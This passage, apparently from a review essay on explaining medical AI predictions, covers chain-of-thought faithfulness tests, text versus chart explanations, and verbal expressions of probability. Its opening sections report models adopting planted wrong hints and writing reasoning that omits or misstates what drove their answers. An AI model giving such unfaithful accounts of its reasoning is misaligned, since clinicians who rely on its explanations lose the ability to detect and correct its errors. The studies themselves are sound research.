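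Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added hints such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions and gave them to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of its explanations, while the other two almost never did.

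Mentioning the hint didn't make Claude much better at resisting it, since it still chose the hinted wrong answer 80% of the time. But mentioning it gave the reader a chance to notice the problem. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might sway a model in a similar way, and a doctor would want to know that the model had simply adopted it. The experiment used much blunter hints, so it can't show how often this would happen. The researchers also tested a subtler cue, always putting the correct answer to the example questions in position B, but it had little effect on the models' answers.

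### Removing the reasons

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, removing or altering that reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and the answer often stayed the same. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* reports that the results varied with the task and that larger models often did worse. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a version of the test for medical images, in which a language model changes one decisive detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right", so that the text supports a different answer.

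Other researchers have removed the evidence the reasoning cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every step with a short quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases. Bolla and colleagues had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers, then removed each concept from the question. This changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

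Their worked example is about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini concluded that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and would have a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features or the mother's substance use did not. The researchers also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept that drove the answer, but it is a conclusion rather than a finding in their summary of the case, so it isn't clear what they removed to test it.

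Low figures like these are easy to overinterpret, because Afolabi and colleagues' test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats what the remaining evidence already shows. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this criticism. Suppose a man has crushing chest pain, an ECG typical of a heart attack and a high troponin, a blood marker of damage to the heart muscle. A cardiologist would still diagnose a heart attack without the troponin result, but it would be wrong to say that the result played no part in her reasoning.

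In Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept changed 21.2% of correct answers but 39.8% of incorrect ones. The researchers suspect that the models reached correct answers through shortcuts and added clinical reasons afterwards. Another possible explanation is that easy cases often contain several findings that point to the same answer, so removing one would change little even if the model used them all.

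In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined several tests on 14 models. In one, they changed clinical details in exam questions, for example by reversing a symptom or the patient's sex. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

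This number is weaker evidence than it looks, because two clinicians who reviewed a sample of the edited questions judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so there was often no need for a new answer. Text can also be faithful if it leaves out a detail that had no effect on the answer, and Matton and colleagues' method would score it as faithful. The mountain sickness example is more worrying, because the text discusses an illness that is no longer in the question.

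The other tests support the conclusion more directly. Damaging the written reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. In the nine standard models that the researchers ran themselves, writing out the reasoning first typically gave no improvement over answering directly. At least on these questions, the models' answers seem to have depended little on the written reasoning. But most of the models were small, and every question was multiple choice. A larger model working through a complicated case may depend more on what it writes.

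### Whether a good argument is enough

Xu, Gao and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer. They don't treat this as proof that the reasoning is unfaithful, because unfaithful reasoning would also have to misdescribe what did drive the answer. They add that decorative text could still help a reader check the answer, but they didn't test this.

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's stated reasoning should not count as an explanation. As *CoreThink* (2025) summarises their argument, such reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model reliably, and it can mislead people who use it in fields such as healthcare. On this view, a doctor who reads a list of symptoms has learned nothing dependable about when the model will fail. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found in *Are self-explanations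 from Large Language Models faithful?* that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, so a good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another.

The opposing view is that a clinician mainly needs an argument she can check against the patient. She can examine the X-ray or repeat a blood test, but she can't inspect the model's calculations, and a complete account of them might be useless to her. Swartout's digitalis program showed that text can be faithful to a program and still lack the medical reason for its advice. In label-conditioned generation, where the software writes reasons for a diagnosis already chosen, a checkable argument may be all the software can provide.

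*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning is a compressed account that cannot list every influence, so leaving out a hint may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false report, but it is less reassuring when the missing influence is the patient's sex or a hint that determined the answer.

In the invented triage case, each view would help to catch a different error. A doctor reads that Karen probably has reflux, notices that the argument leaves out the sweating, orders an ECG and corrects the mistake. The text was useful to her even though it omitted the influence of the swap. But it would not show her that the model tends to recommend fewer ECGs for patients like Karen, and she might miss the next case if its written argument were better. An audit that swaps patients' details could reveal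 this tendency, but not whether Karen herself needs an ECG. If sex was the cause, a faithful explanation would have exposed both problems by giving Karen's sex as a reason for not ordering the test.

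## Comprehension: text compared with charts and feature scores

An explanation can report exactly what a model computed and still not help a doctor who misreads it. Putting the explanation into sentences may not solve this, because clinicians read charts all day and some questions are easier to answer from a picture. Some of the most careful comparisons of text and charts come from neonatal intensive care, in studies that were not about explaining predictions.

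### Graphs and written summaries of the same baby

In neonatal intensive care, monitors continuously record a baby's heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood gases, and staff usually see the readings as line graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether written summaries would help staff make better decisions. In the study, 40 doctors and nurses saw a series of scenarios, half as graphs and half as text, and picked the appropriate actions from a list of 18. Two experts had written the texts, which described about 40 minutes of readings without interpreting them. Participants picked more of the appropriate actions when they read text, and they worked equally fast with both displays. Most of them still preferred the graphs, so their preferences were a poor guide to which display was more effective,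 at least for this task.

Reiter, Gatt and colleagues report in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* that some of these summaries took several hours to write. The BabyTalk project therefore tried to have a computer write them. Its program, BT-45, detected patterns such as spikes and drops in the readings, ranked events mainly by medical importance, and turned the ones it selected into several paragraphs of text.

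*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) tested BT-45 with 35 staff from a neonatal unit in Edinburgh. Each participant saw 24 scenarios from the records of former patients: eight as graphs, eight as texts by experienced clinicians and eight as texts by BT-45. The score for a scenario was the share of the appropriate actions that a participant chose, minus the share of the inappropriate ones. Someone who chose 1 of 2 appropriate actions and 2 of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

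| Average score | Graphs | Clinicians' text | Computer's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The clinicians' text again led to significantly better choices than the graphs, although a test of all three displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). The junior nurses seem to have gained most, but with only eight or nine people in each group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. As in the earlier experiment, the display made no detectable difference to speed.

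The clinicians' text may have done better partly because of the study's design. The three people who wrote it also decided which actions counted as appropriate. A writer who already thinks that a probe is faulty may be more likely to mention the readings that suggest a fault, although the three tried to keep their medical opinions out of the text and a computer scientist checked the wording for interpretation. The researchers also found no significant differences between the displays in the share of each participant's chosen actions that was appropriate. The text seems to have helped staff find more of the right actions, without making any given choice more likely to be right.

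BT-45's texts were no better than the graphs, so putting readings into sentences was not enough in itself. Reiter and colleagues found that BT-45's texts did as well as the clinicians' in scenarios built around five of the eight main actions, including suction and support for blood pressure, but much worse in the other three. When the main action was to adjust the monitoring equipment, for example, the clinicians' texts scored 0.59 and BT-45's scored 0.22.

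In one of these scenarios, the oxygen sensor gave impossibly high readings while staff were trying to insert a line into a vein. BT-45 correctly classified these readings as false and left them out, because it gave little weight to anything without medical importance. But the false readings showed that the sensor needed attention. Leaving them out also made the text confusing, because it reported that the baby's oxygen level had decreased to 8.1 and then decreased to 9.3, without mentioning that the reading had jumped to 19 in between.

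BT-45 also tended to describe each measurement separately. In a scenario about temperature, it gave the core temperature, then the toe temperature, and reported in a new paragraph that the toe temperature had fallen. The clinicians wrote, "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down", where T2 is the toe temperature. The two texts contain almost the same information, but the clinicians' version directly contrasts the two readings.

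These texts described a baby, not a model's output, and gave no advice that could be wrong, so the experiments can't show whether a written explanation helps clinicians judge a prediction. The benefit of good selection probably does carry over. A 45-minute scenario contains thousands of readings, many of them false, and a skilled writer had already picked out the ones that mattered and grouped related ones together. A language model that narrates feature scores also has to select and group information, but it can help less because a chart with six bars contains little noise to remove. It can still make BT-45's mistake, as the narration of the 74-year-old woman's intensive care risk did when it left out her normal blood pressure.

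### A shorter text, and a picture in place of a text

Selecting which information to show can help even when both displays are mostly text. In an experiment by Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, 2013), 12 doctors and nine final-year medical students prepared to meet two cancer patients for the first time. They had the hospital's own documents for one patient and three computer-written summaries for the other. They then answered ten questions, such as when chemotherapy began, what surgery the patient had had and where the cancer had come back.

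The clinicians answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the hospital documents. This difference could be due to chance, but the summaries cut the time they needed by just over half. One patient's file contained 43 documents, so much of the time saved presumably came from having less to search. The program had also identified how events were connected before writing the summaries, so it could report that a biopsy revealed cancer and that the patient started chemotherapy because of it. A doctor might otherwise have to piece these facts together from several letters.

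The questions suited the summaries because they were about the main events that any summary of a cancer patient's history would cover. A doctor with a more unusual question might still need the file. The experiment compared a short text with a long one, so it also provides no evidence about charts.

In a second search experiment, doctors did better with graphics than with text. *Design of a graphical and interactive interface* (Lamy, Venot and colleagues, 2008) describes a display for the safety information in drug monographs, the reference texts that list a drug's contraindications, interactions and side effects. The display places icons on a simplified drawing of the body, and clicking an icon brings up the relevant passage. Eleven general practitioners answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they could prescribe a drug without precaution to a patient with a certain disease. They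 answered 2.2 times faster with the icons than with the ordinary text, and made 1.7 times fewer errors.

The icons saved more time when the monograph was long and when the answer was implicit. If a drug is safe for patients with kidney disease, its monograph may not mention the kidneys, so the doctor has to read the whole section to be sure. On the icon display, she can tell immediately from a greyed-out kidney. The same problem arises with written explanations of predictions. A chart with a fixed row for every input would show a doctor at once whether kidney function affected a prediction. With a narrated explanation, she would have to read to the end, and if it didn't mention kidney function, she still wouldn't know whether kidney function had no effect or the language model had left it out.

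The size of the advantage is less certain. The doctors had attended a two-hour meeting about the icons and practised for another two to seven hours, which few hospitals would require for a single display. The researchers also assembled the test monographs from randomly chosen paragraphs in random order, which probably made them harder to search than real ones. The icon display also contained the same passages, which doctors could open by clicking, so the study did not compare icons alone with text.

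### The same scores in bars and in sentences

Unlike the experiments above, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of explaining a prediction. The researchers tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from details such as age, smoking and symptoms. The participants were 94 members of the public, standing in for patients, and 69 medical students, standing in for clinicians.

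The researchers varied the content by using two kinds of feature score. One was SHAP, whose scores here explained the difference from a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, not from the model's average output. The other kind, Occlusion-1, is simpler. It changes one input to the healthy person's value, leaves everything else alone and records how far the risk moves:

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline value)

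One of the fictional patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Subtracting each Occlusion-1 score from this figure gives the risk the algorithm would estimate if only that one input changed:

| Input, and its baseline value | Score (percentage points) | Risk after the change |
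|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing → none | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 → 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion → none | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoker → non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite → none | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 → 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

Unlike SHAP scores, these scores don't have a useful total. They add up to about 108 points, although the predicted risk is only 31.9%, because the inputs reinforce one another and removing any of the top few takes away most of the risk.

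Participants saw SHAP scores only as a bar chart. They saw Occlusion-1 scores either as a bar chart or as a list of sentences, one of which read "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". A short note above every explanation, including the charts, said how to interpret the numbers. Each person judged two patients with the SHAP chart and two with one of the Occlusion-1 versions, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they thought they understood each explanation:

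| Subjective comprehension | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups felt they understood the Occlusion-1 text better than the SHAP chart. The Occlusion-1 chart had no statistically significant advantage over the SHAP chart in either group. Rago and colleagues conclude that the format of an explanation often matters more than its content.

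The ratings from the public support this. The public saw the same Occlusion-1 numbers as text and as a chart, and rated the text about a point higher. The students' ratings fit the conclusion less well. The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text almost equally, and both above the SHAP chart, which looks more like an effect of content. Only the text's lead over the SHAP chart was statistically significant, but the Occlusion-1 chart's estimated lead was nearly as large (0.51 points against 0.67), and the sample was too small to show whether the two leads differed. Trust followed a similar pattern. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the students showed a clear increase in trust only for the Occlusion-1 chart.

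The results so far concern subjective comprehension. To test what participants had understood, the researchers asked them to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four definitions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converting the paper's odds to probabilities gives a typical participant between about a 24% and 39% chance of being right, depending on the group and the type of score. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was clearly better than guessing. This is a poor result, because the note above each explanation had already given the answer in similar words.

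Participants did much better when asked the easier question of which input was most important, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students answering correctly for at least three of their four patients. Most participants could identify that input but had trouble interpreting its number.

That misunderstanding could matter to a patient. A doctor who reads that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%" might take it as a relative increase, even though the sentence is short, grammatical and true to the calculation. The doctor could then conclude that the risk without the symptom would be about 24%, when the algorithm's estimate would be 1.1%. English guidelines use a risk of 3% as the threshold for an urgent cancer referral. If the woman later explained that she had only had a sore throat for a day, a doctor who had misread the sentence would still think her risk was far above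 the threshold, when the algorithm would put it below.

The study can't show whether text improves tested comprehension. The researchers combined the definitions test results for the Occlusion-1 charts and texts because the correct definition was the same for both. The only measured benefits of the text were therefore that people felt they understood it better and trusted it more.

The experiment also had no text version of SHAP, because Rago and colleagues doubted that anyone could put SHAP into words both simply and accurately. But developers already generate such sentences with templates and language models, so the most useful comparison for judging them would be between SHAP bars and SHAP sentences. The sentences in the experiment listed numbers in words and gave no medical reasons, so the results may not apply to explanations that include them.

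Other work suggests that expertise affects which format people prefer, and that people may not understand their preferred format best. According to Rago and colleagues' summary, Szymanski and colleagues (2021) found that people without expertise preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more often than textual ones. The neonatal staff were experts, but they too preferred one format and performed better with another. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes a test in which generated text was added to SHAP charts. Laypeople reported the clearest gain in understanding, while experts did not object to the text but wanted it short.

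### Feature scores, counterfactuals and rules

In 2026, several groups asked clinicians to compare different types of explanation. Attribution explanations give feature scores, counterfactual explanations describe a change to the patient's data that would alter the prediction, and rule-based explanations list conditions that are enough to produce it. Feature scores did best in each study. But the researchers usually gave each type its own format, so the studies can't separate clinicians' reactions to a rule from their reactions to reading it as text.

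*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) interviewed 15 professionals, most of them cardiologists, about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. In a pilot reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten physicians rated explanations of patients' risk.

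| | Feature scores | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Importance value for each input and time | Line plots | Text |
| Haas and colleagues | SHAP diagram | Table of numbers | Text |
| *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* | SHAP charts | Text | Not included |

Participants in Brown and colleagues' survey rated their agreement that they understood each explanation, from −2 to +2. During the five cases, the average rating was 0.88 for feature scores, 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. When participants were asked again at the end, rules averaged 0.82 and feature scores 0.85, and the differences between the explanation types were no longer significant. Perhaps the rules looked strange at first and participants got used to them. These ratings show how well participants thought they understood the explanations; the survey didn't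 test their understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers.

Such questions might have revealed misunderstandings, because a rule is easy to misread. One rule in the survey was, in effect, that the model would predict a high risk if lactate was above 1.4, the respiratory rate was above 20, the heart rate was above 92 and the patient was receiving extra oxygen. Together, these conditions are enough to keep the prediction high, almost whatever the other inputs are. The predicted risk would not necessarily fall if the heart rate came down to 85, since the remaining conditions might be enough without it. A counterfactual shows directly whether such a change would lower the prediction, and a reader could wrongly assume that the rule does too.

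Haas and colleagues found a stronger preference, with 12 of the 15 participants ranking the SHAP diagram first and ten ranking the written rule last. Ten participants criticised the rule's clinical relevance, and the researchers report that clinicians found it superficial. Only four criticised its format, and four praised it for being quick to read, so participants seem to have objected more to the rule's content than to its written form.

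The interviews also showed that people can like a chart before they know what its numbers mean, which is a reason for caution about relying on preferences. Seven participants showed some confusion about SHAP, the favourite, compared with six for the counterfactuals and four for the rule. Some were unsure what a SHAP value is or where the rule's thresholds came from. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," said one cardiologist with 25 years of experience. A brief explanation cleared up the initial confusion, and the counts are too small to rank the formats.

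In the pilot study, written counterfactuals did nearly as well as the best-rated chart, scoring 4.2 out of 5 against 4.5. The two explained different things, because the chart was a SHAP summary of which inputs mattered most across all patients, while a counterfactual is about one patient. Clinicians liked statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" because they gave them something to tell patients. That statement describes what the model would output for a patient with lower cholesterol, but a reader could easily take it as a promise about treatment. Lowering this patient's cholesterol might have a different effect.

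A rule may also be hard to read just because it is raw program output. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a test in which 30 people looked at a prediction of lymphoedema, a swelling of the arm, with the reasons shown as raw rules, a radar chart or a plain list of contributing factors with percentages. AI experts and non-experts alike found the raw rules harder to interpret than the chart or the list. Since the list was also text, processing the output mattered more here than the choice between text and a chart.

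### Which tasks suit words and which suit graphics

The evidence for text is strongest when readers have to pick a few important facts out of many, as in the neonatal experiments, or follow a sequence of events, as with the cancer histories. In both cases, the benefit depended on the writer or program choosing the right facts. Text can also explain what a finding implies. A bar can show that lactate raised a risk estimate by 0.70, but a sentence is needed to add that the blood sample was taken just after a seizure, so the result may be weak evidence of infection. This advantage is plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether sentences help clinicians draw the right conclusion from a prediction.

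Graphics suit comparison and search. A doctor can see from the lengths of two bars that lactate counted for about twice as much as age, without reading either number. Graphics can also save time, depending on the task, though the neonatal staff were no faster with graphs than with text. In *The design and evaluation of a graphical display for laboratory data*, 12 physicians reviewed laboratory results from children in intensive care. They took 3.6 minutes per assessment with small line graphs and 4.4 minutes with a table. Because the comparison was with a table of numbers, it does not show that graphs are faster than sentences.

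The evidence on trends is mixed. A line graph would have shown the jump in oxygen that BT-45 left out, and a cardiologist whom Haas and colleagues interviewed wanted to see how values had changed, because a steep rise can matter more than a single result. But the neonatal staff made better choices from a good description of the trends than from the graphs. Text written by a skilled person is probably more useful than a graph, but a graph is probably safer when nobody can check the text.

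Febretti and colleagues (2014), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, gave nurses the same kind of decision support as text, tables or graphs, and found that the format's effect on their efficiency varied with how well they could read graphs. This is one reason to show both text and graphs. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated a chart of a patient's symptoms with a short narrative summary highest for interpretability, and several asked for brief notes instead of full sentences. These ratings show that clinicians found the combination clear, but not whether they would have answered more questions correctly with it.

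## How words such as "likely" convey a model's uncertainty

A program that turns a chart into a sentence may also replace a number with a word. A chart could show the 74-year-old woman's risk of needing intensive care as 24%, while the sentence describes it as "elevated". From the word, her doctor learns that the risk is above average, which the figure alone doesn't show. But "elevated" could also describe a risk of 12% or 60%. If the hospital reviews every patient whose risk is above 20%, the doctor can't tell from the word whether this patient qualifies. The word may also stay the same if the estimate rises to 40% overnight.

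Words have advantages too. A figure of 24% can look more exact than it is, since a model trained on slightly different records might have given 18% or 31%. A sentence can also express a different degree of certainty about each claim. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample X-ray report in which an opacity in the right lung "may represent pneumonia". The report states the opacity as fact and only the diagnosis as uncertain, which a single percentage for pneumonia would not show.

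How "likely" relates to the model's uncertainty depends on how the software chose the word. A template can follow a fixed rule, such as printing "likely" whenever the probability is above 60%. Kayser's generators learned to imitate radiologists' sentences, including the hedges, so "likely" in their output may mostly reflect how sure a radiologist would sound about a similar image. A language model describing a prediction may use whatever word reads well, unless the developer gives it a rule.

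### The numbers doctors attach to words

Even when the software follows a rule, the reader may not know it. O'Brien (1989), in *Words or numbers?*, asked general practitioners to imagine telling a patient how likely a drug was to cause a headache, and to put a percentage on each of 23 phrases. The table compares the answers of 52 doctors with two earlier surveys of medical professionals, Bryant and Norman's *Expressions of Probability* (1980) and *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* by Kong, Barnett and Mosteller (1986):

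| Phrase | Bryant and Norman (mean) | Kong and colleagues (median) | O'Brien (median) | Middle half of O'Brien's doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 77% | 70% | 75% | 60–80% |
| Likely | 73% | about 70% | 70% | 60–80% |
| Possible | 47% | 20% | 25% | 20–40% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 11% | 13% | 10–20% |

The averages are close except for "possible". The first survey's use of a mean explains little of that gap, because O'Brien's own mean for "possible" was only 30%. Across 20 studies, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990) that the averages for most of 52 expressions varied only modestly, but that "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. In Ott's survey of 131 American doctors, *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted* (2021), the mean for "possible" was 35%, with a standard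 deviation of 23 points.

Even when average interpretations of a word are similar, individual doctors can interpret it very differently. About a quarter of the doctors in O'Brien's study took "likely" to mean 60% or less, and about a quarter took it to mean 80% or more. If two of the doctors were picked at random, there would be roughly a one in eight chance of getting one from each group, with interpretations at least 20 percentage points apart. Answers varied much more for "significant chance", with the middle half running from 23% to 70%.

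Ott's way of counting makes the disagreement look even larger. For "probably", 83% of the doctors gave an answer other than 75%, the most common one, but that count includes anyone who said 70%, and a five-point difference would rarely change what a doctor does.

Mosteller and Youtz suggest as a rough rule that adding "very" to a probability word halves its distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. A language model that adds "very" for emphasis could therefore raise the apparent risk by 15 percentage points without any change in the prediction.

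The meaning of a word also depends on what it describes. O'Brien describes an experiment by Mapes in which two groups of general practitioners gave a number for "rare" side effects. When the drugs were beta-blockers, 59.4% of the doctors took "rare" to mean less than 1 in 1,000, but only 20.7% did when the drugs were antihistamines. O'Brien suggests that the doctors drew on what they already knew about each drug. Readers of a model's explanation will probably do the same, even if its template always prints "rare" below the same fixed threshold.

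### Hedging in radiology reports

Radiologists have long had to express doubt in words that other doctors must act on. According to MIT News, the probabilities radiologists assign to "consistent with" cluster between 90% and 100%, while those for "may represent" are spread out around 50%.

Other doctors don't always interpret these phrases as radiologists do. *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists* found that radiologists took "suspicious for", "consistent with" and "compatible with" to mean a higher probability of metastatic cancer than primary care physicians did. *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2021) found that radiologists and emergency physicians agreed on most of 18 phrases but not on "compatible with". *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which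 covered seven American academic centres, found that the two groups' typical answers differed little for most phrases, though "compatible with" was again an exception. Individual doctors within each group differed widely.

This is a problem for systems that learn from radiology reports, because "compatible with" is one of the phrases Kayser used to find explanatory sentences for training. A system could learn to use the phrase as radiologists do, and a family doctor might then read it as less certain than a radiologist would mean it.

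One remedy is to give each term a fixed meaning. Panicek and Hricak, in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a list of certainty terms that they developed in 2009 and include in every radiology report. Readers need to see the list because even official definitions differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range for "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, found that 86% of referring physicians welcomed the idea of a standard list, but 28% of radiologists were only partly receptive and 4% disapproved.

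### Of 100 findings called "likely"

A source of predictions is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. In symbols:

E[Y | S] = S

S is the stated probability, and Y is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if absent. The left-hand side is the share of findings with stated probability S that are present.

Suppose a system describes pneumonia as "likely" in 100 patients, and its developer has defined "likely" as 60%. If 60 of them have pneumonia, the system is calibrated. A doctor who takes "likely" to mean 85% will still expect 85 cases, which is 25 too many.

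The error matters if it changes the clinician's decision. Suppose she starts antibiotics immediately when the probability of pneumonia is above 75%, and otherwise orders a CT scan first. If she had seen "60%", she would have ordered scans. Because she reads "likely" as 85%, she treats all 100 patients immediately, expecting 15 of them not to have pneumonia, but 40 don't. If the developer instead means 85% and she reads it as 60%, the 85 patients with pneumonia wait for a scan before treatment. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (2026) lists delayed treatment and unnecessary intervention as results of inconsistent readings of hedges.

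Two errors can also cancel out. If the developer uses "likely" to mean 85%, but only 60 of the 100 patients described that way have pneumonia, a doctor who takes the word to mean 60% has the right number by luck. So a check of whether the model's words inform readers correctly has to include what readers take them to mean, as well as the model's probabilities.

### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

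Wang and colleagues built such a check. They represent each phrase as a distribution rather than a single number. The distribution is a curve showing how much weight people give to each probability between 0% and 100%. "Maybe", for example, could be a symmetrical hump centred on 50%. For radiology, they fitted the curves to a survey of 142 radiologists.

They then collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from one Boston hospital, with the two scans no more than 12 hours apart. A language model extracted each condition and the phrase attached to it. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. A finding described as "likely" counted towards several probability levels, in proportion to the curve for "likely". At each level, the researchers compared the stated probability with the share of findings that the CT confirmed. The average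 gap, weighted by how often each level occurs, is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated writer.

Findings that the radiologists called "likely" tended to be present less often than the word implies, and those they called "possible" more often. The pattern varied by radiologist and by condition, with overconfidence about infection and generally underconfidence about atelectasis. These results may not hold for ordinary X-rays, because patients who have a CT scan within hours of an X-ray are often sicker or harder to diagnose.

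To improve calibration, Wang and colleagues look for phrases to swap. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving quantities from one set of places to another with the lowest total penalty. Here it moves uses of one phrase to another, and the penalty for each move is its effect on the calibration error. This produces advice a person can follow, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". For pulmonary oedema, the advice was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may", and this reduced the error on reports the researchers had set aside for testing.

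They made these swaps on paper, so we don't know whether radiologists would accept the advice or be able to follow it. Software could apply it automatically. But better wording doesn't help if the writer can't detect the finding. Someone who wrote "may" about every patient could be well calibrated if half of them had the condition, but the reports wouldn't help identify which patients had it.

The same paper tests language models on general science questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models stated their confidence either as a number or by choosing from 12 phrases. Lower errors are better:

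| Calibration error | SciQ, number | SciQ, phrase | TruthfulQA, number | TruthfulQA, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Words seem to do better than numbers in these results, but GPT-4o had supplied both the 12 phrases and their meanings. In a separate comparison on SciQ, GPT-4o's error was 0.11 with its own definitions and 0.20 with definitions from a survey of 123 people, most of them undergraduates. The other two models also did worse with the survey definitions. A model's "probably" can therefore be well calibrated under the model's own definition and still mislead a person. The models date from 2024 and the questions weren't clinical, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about a current medical system, but developers would still need to check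 whose definitions they are using.

A simpler safeguard is to print both the word and the number, as in "Pneumonia is likely (60%)". Ott recommends putting the number in brackets after the word whenever the writer knows it. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) also favour a combined scale in *Medicine in words and numbers*. They found that the most experienced general practitioners preferred numbers while the less experienced preferred words, though these doctors were giving estimates, not reading someone else's. Printing the number also makes errors easier to find, because a hospital can compare "60%" with what happened to its patients.

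### What hedged wording does to reliance

Wording can have a very large effect on whether people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a paper about language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, lists how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| Opening words | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
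| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the listed rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance, though the difference between 4% and 96% could not. A clinician who can examine the patient or the X-ray may react less strongly to the wording. More importantly, the list doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show whether hedging protected people from errors or led them to reject good advice.

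Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined how language models' expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", affect users' reliance and trust. Calisto, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) studied assertiveness in an AI agent that communicates with clinicians about medical images. A 2025 follow-up on breast imaging looked at adapting the communication to the clinician's expertise.

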